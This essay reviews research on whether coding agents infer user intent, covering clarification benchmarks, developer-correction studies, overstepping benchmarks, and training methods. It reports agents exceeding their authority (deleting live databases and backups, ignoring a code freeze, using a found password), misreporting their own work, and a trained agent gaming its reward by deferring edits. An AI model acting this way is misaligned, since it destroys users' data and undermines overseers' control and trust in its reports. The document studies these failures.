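Asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap between Luna's results with no client and its results with the full requirements. For Flash, it closed 52%. Luna failed 51 tasks with the client available. It would have completed about 26 more with the full requirements, so roughly half of its failures came from information it didn't obtain or didn't understand, and the other half were programming failures.

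These figures support the weak form of the specification claim, since the client had the missing information and the agents did far better once they could ask for it. However, the 6% and 5% probably make guessing look worse than it would be in practice. The tests run the software through agreed commands and data formats, which an agent often has to learn from the client. A program that did what the client wanted but used another format could fail them.

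The agents also stopped asking too soon. By the end of the conversation, the simulated client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The benchmark's rules are partly responsible, because when an agent asks for all the requirements at once, the client must ask it to pick a topic instead of answering. Many real clients would gladly tell a freelancer everything they could think of.

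Agents were more likely to implement a requirement if they could explain it. Across the nine models, the code passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, 73% to 88% of those it had explained partly, and 34% to 68% of those it had got wrong. Better understanding may not explain the whole difference, because some requirements may be easier both to explain and to program.

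Developers who check an agent's understanding before it starts still have to test the software, because the agent's code may not match its explanation. In one task, Luna's explanation correctly required the program to reject badly formed records, but its code converted an invalid empty record into a valid empty list and accepted it. In another, Luna's explanation didn't mention what a filter should return when nothing matches, but its code handled this correctly.

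Luna and Flash did worse when they could alternate between asking questions and programming than when they could ask only at the start. Luna's completion rate fell from 49% to 26%, Flash's fell from 39% to 13%, and both models' clarification scores also fell. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their own early assumptions with what the client said later. This may be a weakness of these two models, since a human programmer would normally benefit from asking a question halfway through.

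### Guessing first and checking

An assistant can also combine guessing and asking. The alignment researcher Seth Herd has proposed that an AI system should "do what I mean and check". It would work out what an instruction most likely means, and check with the person before acting on a doubtful reading or doing something with serious consequences. Herd has much more powerful systems in mind, but a coding assistant could do the same by stating its reading of the request before it starts, as Terry and colleagues suggested for the TODO app.

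If the assistant checks only when it has doubts, the proposal has the same weakness as the cost rule, because an assistant that wrongly believes 98% of users want format A won't check. It could instead state its interpretation every time. Suppose the user takes one minute to read "I'll export the filtered invoices in format A" and notices a wrong interpretation 80% of the time. When the assistant is right 98% of the time, checking takes an average of 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 × 60 = 1.24 minutes, barely more than the 1.2 minutes for guessing. When it is right only 70% of the time, checking takes 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 60 = 4.6 minutes instead of 18, plus the time to type a correction.

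A short check therefore protects against overconfidence and takes little time. It also helps when small doubts add up. If an assistant is 95% sure of each of five separate details, and each mistake would waste an hour, no single detail justifies a five-minute question. But the five guesses together would waste an average of 15 minutes, so it would be worth sending one message that lists them all and takes eight minutes to answer.

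The summary can list only the assumptions the assistant has identified. If the assistant hasn't considered whether cancelled invoices belong in the export, the summary probably won't mention them, and the user may not think of them either. Users who see a summary before every small change may also stop reading. If they notice only 10% of wrong readings, the check in the 70% case takes an average of 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 17.2 minutes, hardly better than guessing.

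### Clients who don't know the answer

The simulated users in these experiments are unusually well informed. In ClarifyCodeBench, every key question has a written answer. The user in Ambig-SWE has the full report and is told which files need changing. The client in SWE-Clar has all the requirements, and a second model reviews every reply before the agent receives it.

Even this client made mistakes. The reviewer sent back 561 of 4,418 first drafts, and about 300 of those, or 7% of all drafts, contained an error. Revision removed most of these errors. Real clients answer from memory and have no such reviewer.

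Real clients also don't reveal everything at the start. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The other 31% came up later, so a freelancer who had stopped asking by then would have missed them. The timing doesn't show whether those clients had forgotten to mention something or hadn't decided yet.

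The rule for when to ask can allow for users who don't know the answer. Suppose a user answers correctly with probability a, and otherwise admits not knowing and leaves the assistant to its best guess. A question is then worth asking when a × (1 − p) × L > c. For the invoice export, where the assistant is 70% sure (p = 0.7), at least 28% of users must know the answer. When the assistant is 90% sure, at least 83% must know. So when the assistant is less sure, asking can be worthwhile even if most users can't answer.

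Asking a user what to do is riskier when she is confidently wrong than when she admits she doesn't know. The shop owner in TiGanEval's payment example believes that timed-out payments have failed. If the assistant asks whether to charge those customers again, she will say yes, giving it permission to charge them twice. The assistant should read the logs first and tell her what they show.

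## What goes wrong in real sessions, and permissions left unstated

Simulated users answer an agent's questions, but real developers also complain, change their minds and quietly fix the code themselves. Tang and colleagues used the complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories to find out what goes wrong in ordinary work. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

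### What developers corrected

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each full session and record every episode in which the developer objected, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of its 29,896 records. In some of the discarded records, the developer had never objected to what the agent did, while others concerned seemingly missing work that the agent might have done outside the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

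The table gives the share of episodes of each type. An episode can belong to more than one type, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All sessions | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had set | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
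| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Misread requests are the problem closest to a failure to infer what the user wants. One developer asked whether the agent could paginate a web page, and the agent made the page load more items as the reader scrolled. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. In 44% of misread requests, the developer had left out something important.

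Across all types, Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of episodes to an unclear or incomplete instruction and 36% to an agent's failure to follow a clear one. They could not determine the cause of another 27%, so unclear or incomplete instructions could account for at most 42% of episodes.

These labels are rough. GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the experts' final labels in 72% of a sample, and the experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65%. The broken constraints also seem to include some that nobody had stated. In the paper's main example, a developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent destroyed existing users' data by changing the cloud settings. According to the paper, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. Because this example is a failure of inference, the share of episodes in which agents broke stated constraints may be lower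 than 38%.

In about nine in ten episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8% caused easily reversed damage, such as a broken build. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because an agent exceeded its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, which is rare for a single developer but not for a company that runs thousands of sessions a day.

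In 91% of cases where the log records how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after the developer pushed back. This figure is a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because when an agent fixes a mistake before the developer notices, there is no developer correction to count.

### A falling rate and a changing mix

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Part of the fall is probably due to growing use of the command line, where the rate was 0.051, compared with 0.132 in editors. But a complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the rate by only about 0.08, and Tang and colleagues' trend line falls by about 0.12 over those 15 months. Something else must have improved too, though it could have been the developers' skill at using agents.

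Over the same period, the share of episodes involving broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports grew, while the share involving faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested extra work shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and finished tasks, while it is harder to measure whether an assistant respects constraints and reports honestly.

Episodes that involve a broken constraint can become less frequent even as their share of all episodes grows. Suppose episodes fall from 16 to 6 per 100 messages while that share rises from 30% to 45%. Developers then see 2.7 such episodes per 100 messages instead of 4.8.

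The share of broken constraints rose in both editor and command-line sessions. The rise in inaccurate self-reports is statistically significant only when both kinds of session are combined, so the rise may partly reflect the move to the command line, where such reports are more common.

The share of misread requests fell in the combined data but rose slightly within each setting, by an amount that could be due to chance. Agents therefore seem to misread requests less often than before, but there is no sign that this problem is shrinking faster than the others.

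### What the corrections leave out

A developer who silently rejects a change, or rewrites it by hand, leaves no complaint in the log. Developers will probably complain when the agent breaks an explicit rule, but they may just fix a small bug in the editor. The table therefore probably overstates the share of broken constraints and understates the share of faulty code. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, such as the export that omits cancelled invoices. All the developers had made their logs public, so they may not be typical.

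*SWE-chat* (2026) introduced the collection that supplied more than a quarter of the sessions. The collection's records show which code the agent wrote and which the human wrote, so some of the silent corrections are visible. According to Tang and colleagues, only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final commits, the versions that developers saved to the project's history. Developers also discard good code when they change their plans, so the other 56% is not an error rate.

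How often agents appear to fail depends heavily on what researchers count. Tang and colleagues cite a finding from SWE-chat that users pushed back in 41% of turns. Their own rate on the command line was about an eighth of that, at 0.051 episodes per message, even though most of those command-line sessions came from SWE-chat. One episode can include several complaints, and Tang and colleagues kept only episodes with good evidence.

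The same problem arises when comparing their 15%, which is a share of complaints, with the finding by Liu and colleagues that in 56% of sessions the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. A developer who adds "make it work on phones too" has supplied a missing requirement without correcting anyone, so the addition counts towards the 56% but not the 15%.

Liu and colleagues studied only 100 sessions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 65%. The sessions were also long, averaging 17 user messages, which left plenty of room for new requirements to emerge. The 52% figure for useful later requirements that agents could have inferred is harder to assess because the paper does not report how often the annotators agreed.

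### Which object the user meant

An agent may understand what the user wants done and still not know what it is allowed to change. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. The tasks include deleting old branches of a project, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or live systems. The project and the correct action stay the same across versions. After each run, a program checks whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. The researchers count either as overstepping.

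| Agent software and model | Runs in which it acted | Runs in which it overstepped | Overstepping as a share of runs with action | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 28% | 58% | 38% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 32% | 56% | 11% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 46% | 56% | 2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27% | 56% | 45% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

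The paper's abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs broke at least one limit, but these percentages count only the runs in which the agent acted. Of all runs, 27% to 46% broke a limit. The study also did not include the strongest models available when it appeared in July 2026.

How clearly the instruction identified the object mattered most. When the instruction identified it fully, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of runs. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several objects, the figure was 9%. Agents still acted in 60% of runs with the vaguest references, compared with 71% of runs with a full name.

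When several objects fitted the description, no agent could have reliably picked the right one, so these failures are weak evidence of how well agents infer intent. The agents' mistake was to act without asking. Under the earlier rule for when to ask, an assistant should be surer of its guess before acting when an error would do more damage. These agents barely adjusted for this, acting in 65.5% of runs where the instruction described a contained operation and 64.0% of runs where it described one that could affect shared or live systems.

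Agents asked more often as the reference to the object became vaguer. But they asked less often when the intended action was extremely vague than when it was moderately vague. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see four old branches has an obvious question to ask, whereas a vague aim gives it no particular question. Danger doesn't give it one either, which may be why the agents barely reacted to it.

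The software around a model also affects whether it asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex and 11% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues think this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask, though they did not test that explanation.

### Writing the limits down

Users could try to prevent overstepping by stating what the agent may do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

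The researchers prepared 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one version's prompt included a block headed "Scope of consent", which spelled out what the user had authorised. All the agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off. The table shows how often Claude Code went beyond its authority with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | With the consent block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
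| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Removing the block raised the number of scenarios in which GLM-4.6 took an unauthorised action from none to 13. Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that states the limits in its prompts does not measure whether an agent can infer them.

The effect was much smaller in their main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and several other features. There, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that stated no limits, 12.2% of those with a hint in the README, and 11.8% of those that explicitly stated what was out of scope. Differences this small could be due to chance.

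Varying other features at random makes an effect harder to detect but doesn't by itself reduce its average size. The 76 scenarios were probably unusually sensitive to the wording, as Qu and colleagues also suggest. The results for that set were also unstable. When they repeated the test of MiniMax-M2.7 without the consent block, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

The agent software affected how often agents overstepped more than the wording did. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. Agents in OpenHands still completed more of their tasks than agents in Claude Code, 75% compared with 70%, averaged over three models.

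This is hard to explain as a limit on what the model can infer, because the model and the requests were the same. Sonnet 4.6 could evidently stay within the limits in many of the scenarios where it exceeded them inside Claude Code.

The exact rates are uncertain because a program decided which runs contained an unauthorised action, and people who reviewed 25 of the runs it flagged agreed with it on 19. The rates also don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, since every scenario contains something that might tempt them to. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), in which agents overstepped in 19.5% of tasks, has the same limitation because its scenarios are designed to provoke this behaviour.

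### An ignored freeze and a disputed outage

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. By his public account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database. According to Qu and colleagues, it destroyed more than 1,200 records.

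Ji and colleagues mention this incident among the production failures that motivated their benchmark, and they name underspecified instructions as a core cause of such failures. But by Lemkin's account, he had stated the limit, so the agent did not need to infer it.

When he confronted the agent, it admitted breaking the freeze. This suggests that it could recognise the violation, though language models also tend to agree with angry users. It wrote that it had panicked, but a model can produce a plausible apology without any record of why it acted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy can't delete the live data even if it ignores its instructions.

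Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident that looks more like a wrong inference. An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was reportedly working on the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. The user had meant the work to stay in staging, but Ji and colleagues say nothing in the instruction enforced that limit.

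The cause of a December 2025 outage at Amazon is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed employees, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system. Kiro reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service that customers use to track their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the outage affected one service in one region, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

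The two accounts are largely compatible, since the newspaper describes what the agent did and Amazon explains why nothing stopped it. Amazon is right that tighter access controls would have prevented the outage, but a human engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete the environment. Neither account includes the engineer's instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether Kiro misread a clear request or made a poor choice in carrying out a vague one.

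In autumn 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had sometimes misread their instructions.

### Whether an assistant can infer permission

Every request implies some permission. A developer who types "Add CSV export" has allowed the assistant to edit the code for the invoice screen, and an assistant that asked before opening each file would be useless. Qu and colleagues count actions that the prompt implicitly permits as authorised.

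Predicting that someone would agree is different from having their agreement. Suppose 99 out of 100 developers would let an assistant delete an old backup. An assistant that deletes it every time is right about 99 of them, but the hundredth loses a backup she never agreed to give up. A 1% error rate would be excellent for choosing the format of an export file, but it could be far too high for deletions that nobody can undo.

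The user may also lack the authority to give permission. If the developer wants to delete old records that belong to the accounts department, the assistant may understand her perfectly and still have no right to delete them. Inferring her intentions better can't solve this, because the decision belongs to someone else.

An agent may also have access to something it does not have permission to use. In another of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the user asked an agent to deploy a service to the staging environment. The agent searched the history of past commands, found a database password and used it, although the user had not offered it.

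These cases support the weak form of the specification claim, because part of what is missing is a decision only the right person can make. They do not show that users must write every limit into every request. Nobody could list everything an agent should leave alone, so prohibitions can be incomplete too.

Asking for approval before each action also has a problem, because users may click "approve" without reading. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Nearly all the proposed actions may have been fine, but Anthropic itself gave approval fatigue as a reason for offering a mode with fewer prompts. If a user approves an action without thinking about it, the agent has little more authority to take that action than if it had made a good guess about what the user wanted.

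It makes sense to let assistants infer permission for actions that stay within the user's own project and are easy to undo. They should need explicit permission to delete data, change a live system, use a password they find, or touch anything that belongs to someone else. Users would then see far fewer prompts and be more likely to read them.

Some of these permissions need to be enforced outside the model, because an agent may ignore an instruction, as Replit's did. Ji and colleagues recommend that the operating system block high-risk actions or require outside confirmation, whatever the model has decided. The permissions also have to be narrow. Permission to delete one named staging database for one task leaves little to infer, but an agent with a role that can change every database has to guess which changes its user would accept.

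## Training assistants to infer intent

The best argument that assistants' difficulty inferring intent is temporary is that developers have hardly trained them to do it. A model learning to program typically gets a complete description of a task and earns a reward if its code passes the tests. Asking a question can't help it, because the description already contains the answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the later stage in which people rate the model's answers, usually scores one reply at a time. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this makes models answer immediately even when asking a question would lead to a better result.

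In the invoice example, 70% of users want format A. If training scores only the first reply, based on whether its code does what the user wanted, delivering A scores 0.7 on average. Asking a question scores 0 because the reply contains no code. If training instead scores the finished work and deducts 0.05 for the user's time when the model asks, asking scores 0.95 and guessing still scores 0.7. A model trained the first way will learn not to ask, however capable it is. Developers publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell how well this description still fits.

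### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical description of helping someone whose goal the helper doesn't know. It is another name for the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning mentioned earlier. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Chance picks a goal, θ, and a starting situation. The person sees the goal and the assistant doesn't.
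2. At each step, both of them act. The person acts with the goal in mind, so her actions are evidence about it.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the situation s, the person's action aᴴ, the assistant's action aᴿ and the goal.
4. The assistant chooses its next action from everything it has seen so far.

Both players try to maximise their expected total reward:

J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

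Here t counts the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In a programming task, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

Writing code, watching the user and asking her a question are all actions in this game, and each is worth whatever it adds to the expected total. In the earlier example, guessing the export format risked an hour's rework, or 18 minutes on average, while asking took five minutes, so asking was better. Suppose the developer is also writing a sample file for a test, and in three minutes the assistant will be able to read the format from it with 98% certainty. If she has to wait for the export in the meantime, she loses 3 + 0.02 × 60 = 4.2 minutes on average, slightly less than if the assistant asks. If the assistant uses those three minutes to write the permission check, which is the same for every format,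 watching causes no delay and her average loss falls to 1.2 minutes.

To learn from the sample file, the assistant needs to assume how people with a given goal behave. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, it cannot derive that assumption from behaviour alone. Even if the assistant plays the game perfectly, irreducible uncertainty remains.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

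Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning around an unknown goal quickly takes too much computation. Laidlaw and colleagues used the building game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each of 1,100 positions can hold one of ten kinds of block, counting air, and they estimate that there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for each mistake.

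The researchers first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts an assistant's behaviour directly in response to rewards. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong and reduced its reward. With several modifications, it built 7% of the house.

The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. A neural network uses the game so far to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The algorithm uses these estimates to play out possible continuations and favours actions that do well on average across the houses the person might have in mind. After each batch of games, the network is trained to bring its estimates closer to the actual plan and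 the person's actual moves. This assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

The "person" in these training games was simulated. To make it realistic, the researchers recorded five people playing 18 games. Real people finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. A program that only imitated them finished 41%, because its small errors accumulated. One that only pursued the reward finished 99%. A program that combined imitation with planning finished 75%, the closest to the human figure, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant and compare it with two others.

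| How the assistant learned | Actions the simulated person took | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | – |
| By predicting the person's next action, as autocomplete does | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then by imitating a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| By playing the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, since only about nine of the recorded games included a human assistant to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a move to the left, was helpful. Their results therefore show that assistance games can work on a large problem, but don't show that assistance games beat the methods companies use.

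Sixteen participants each built one house five times, once for practice and then alone and with three assistants in random order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving 1.7 to the one trained by imitation, 3.1 to the one trained on the assistance game, and 4.0 to an experienced human player. The game-trained assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the participant broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

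The human assistant couldn't see the plan either, so the difference between 3.1 and 4.0 probably reflects skill rather than missing information. TiGanEval and Senior SWE-Bench have no such human baseline. But the participants in the trial could see the plan as they built, so none of them were undecided or wanted something other than what the score measured.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

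Wu and colleagues applied a similar idea to chat. They score a reply by how well the conversation is likely to go after it:

MR(reply) = E[ R*(conversation so far + reply + what follows) ]

To estimate this, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user for a few more turns after each candidate reply. The score R* combines the success of the final result, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

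In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a program that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, neither of which the user requested. The other reply asks how the user wants the text processed. The program scored higher when each reply was rated for helpfulness on its own. Both replies scored zero when the code was checked, because the program was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher when the rating took into account the next two or three turns.

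Researchers trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On programming problems that a simulated user described over several turns, the original model's code passed 9.3% of the time. Prompting it to ask questions raised this to 11.0%, and the trained versions reached between 11.7% and 14.0%. Training helped more than prompting alone, but the gains were small and the pass rate remained low.

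Wu and colleagues also studied when the model asks questions. They took a version trained only on programming and gave it questions about written passages, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| The same model after training | 53% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |

Training made the model ask for clarification much more often and improved its ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, in a kind of task it had not practised. This is good evidence that assistants can learn this skill. However, the trained model asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear questions, and GPT-4o, which asked rarely, chose better when to ask.

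Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with the original model, the prompted one or the trained one. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time writers spent by 10.4%, though some people complained that it asked for information they had already given. There was no such trial with programmers.

### Rewarding good questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model that only asks questions. It reads an incomplete bug report and sends the user one set of questions, and a separate agent then uses the answers to fix the bug. The obvious reward would be whether the agent succeeds. But that would mean running the agent from start to finish for every set of questions, and it wouldn't show which question had helped. The researchers instead reward four properties of the questions:

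- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble the model's other questions, including those it asks about other reports.
- **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the full report, which the model can't see.
- **Relevance:** how useful the requested kind of information usually is to the agent.

The final reward is the average of the four scores. Training checks the properties in this order, and a set of questions that scores too low on any one of them gets no reward. Otherwise the model could score well on answerability by asking for facts the user had already stated.

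To measure relevance, the researchers ran an agent on 700 shortened reports and estimated how much each kind of information contributed to its success. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure got a weight of 0.34, details of how to implement the fix 0.18, and the behaviour the user expected 0.11. The underlying estimates were too uncertain to firmly establish this ranking.

Qwen3 8B was first trained to imitate 3,000 examples of questions, then trained with the reward on 1,000 further reports. The results below are for 250 other reports.

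| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B after full training | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model closed 75% of the performance gap between the short report and the full one. It beat GPT-5 by only three bugs out of 250, so its main advantage was needing about two fifths fewer questions. A small model matched a much larger one after a few thousand examples, which supports the view that developers had neglected this skill. GPT-5 was still better at spotting gaps that require a deep understanding of the code.

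The reason the training worked is less clear. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed answerability from the reward, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs. They conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's instructions and worsen its performance. But 34% of that version's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, and the agent fixed 29.6% of the bugs with GPT-5 nano's questions. The share of answerable questions therefore can't explain the whole drop.

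The relevance weights are a bigger concern. They are based on which information helped one agent pass tests, and they rank the behaviour the user expects second-lowest of the six kinds of information. After training, 17% of the model's questions were about expected behaviour, compared with 22% of GPT-5's. Kim and colleagues found, however, that agents fix more bugs when they know the desired behaviour, but not measurably more when they have steps for reproducing the bug. A reward built from these weights could make a model better at collecting information about bugs but less inclined to ask what the user wants.

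### What Anthropic and its customers report

The companies that train the largest models have published much weaker evidence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic removed most of the standing instructions its coding agent receives before the user's request. Tariq Shihipar, of Anthropic's technical staff, linked the change to the company's Fable 5 models. He said early models needed many examples and strict rules, prompts then grew as models understood them better, and examples now tend to constrain the model.

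This is Anthropic's own account, and it includes no measurement of how well the models infer intent. The instructions Anthropic cut were its own, not users'. A model may need fewer general rules about how to behave because training has already taught it those rules, but that would not help it guess what a particular developer wants.

Palazzolo's *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, published by the technology news site The Information in October 2026, describes an unreleased model based on the account of one unnamed person who had used it. EconoTimes' *User Says Unreleased Anthropic Model May Infer Intent From Brief Requests* (2026) repeats the claim that the model may work out a user's purpose from a short prompt, and adds that no benchmark results were available. One person's impression can't show how often the model guesses wrong, especially when a wrong guess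 produces something plausible.

Anthropic released two models on 9 November, announcing them in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Either may be the model in the report. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that early testimonials praise how well the new model understands the user's intent, but he thinks AI wrote the testimonials.

In TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, Shopify engineer Tom Pritchard says that Fable 5.2 is good at refining a loose idea, and that "within a few turns" he can usually tell it to go ahead. He is praising a conversation in which he supplied more information at each turn. His account supports the idea that assistants can get better at drawing out what users want, but not that they can infer it from the first request alone.

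### Ability, context and role

Pritchard's comparison with a senior colleague suggests a different difficulty, because what an assistant should add to a request depends on the project's circumstances, which the request may not mention. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, asks what a model would need to do a senior engineer's job. He gives the example of a request for a command-line calculator. Most users would be baffled if the assistant also built automated tests, crash reporting and usage tracking, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the calculator were about to go out to customers. A more capable model can't deduce which situation applies from the word "calculator".

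A newly hired senior engineer would start learning about a project by reading code and documents, talking to people and doing small tasks. Edward Yang considers three ways for a model to acquire the same knowledge. The user could write it all down, but would have to do so again for every project. The model could gather it, although some of it exists only in people's heads. Or the model could stay with a project and learn from experience, as human engineers do. Even then, however fast it could think, it would have to wait until a feature reached customers to learn what happens.

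The second and third ways fit the present-limitation claim, since developers could build assistants that investigate and remember. But the time it takes to gain experience is a different kind of limit. He expects the nature of progress to change once a task needs more context than the software around the model can supply on the spot. He offers no data for this and doesn't say when it will happen.

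He also points out that users may not want an assistant to act like this. Someone who asks for a small program will be surprised if the agent asks about the company's priorities for the next six months. Part of the gap comes from the role that users and developers give the assistant, including developers' published rules for interpreting requests. An assistant may be able to do a senior engineer's investigation and still be right not to do it, because its user asked for something smaller.

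### Training needs a stand-in for the user

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the score depends on the person's real goal and not on her approval. That is true in Minecraft, where the researchers chose the plan and the computer can check it. A developer's real goal is not recorded, so training must use a proxy, either a simulated user's invented goal, which can be checked, or a real user's goal as judged from her ratings or behaviour.

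The simulated users used for training, like those in the benchmarks, tend to know too much. The one in CollabLLM can refer to the whole problem, and the answers in *Asking What Matters* come from the full bug report. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of its guess, a mistake wastes 30 minutes and a question takes 5. Guessing wastes an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes. Asking a simulated user who can always answer takes 5, so the assistant learns to ask. If only 40% of real users know the answer, the assistant still has to guess for the other 60%, and asking loses an average of 5 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 30 = 8.6 minutes. The training would have made the assistant worse in this situation, but a test with the same simulated user would show an improvement.

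An imperfect simulated user can still be useful, though. The Minecraft assistant practised with a simulation based on five people and then helped 16 participants, and CollabLLM also helped real people write, but both groups had fairly simple tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for programming in which some of the tests that define the goal are hidden from both the assistant and the simulated user. The assistant would then benefit from finding bugs that the user overlooks, provided it couldn't game the tests.

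Training on real users avoids invented answers but makes the goal harder to score. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its agent Composer on how users reacted to its work. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, this made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

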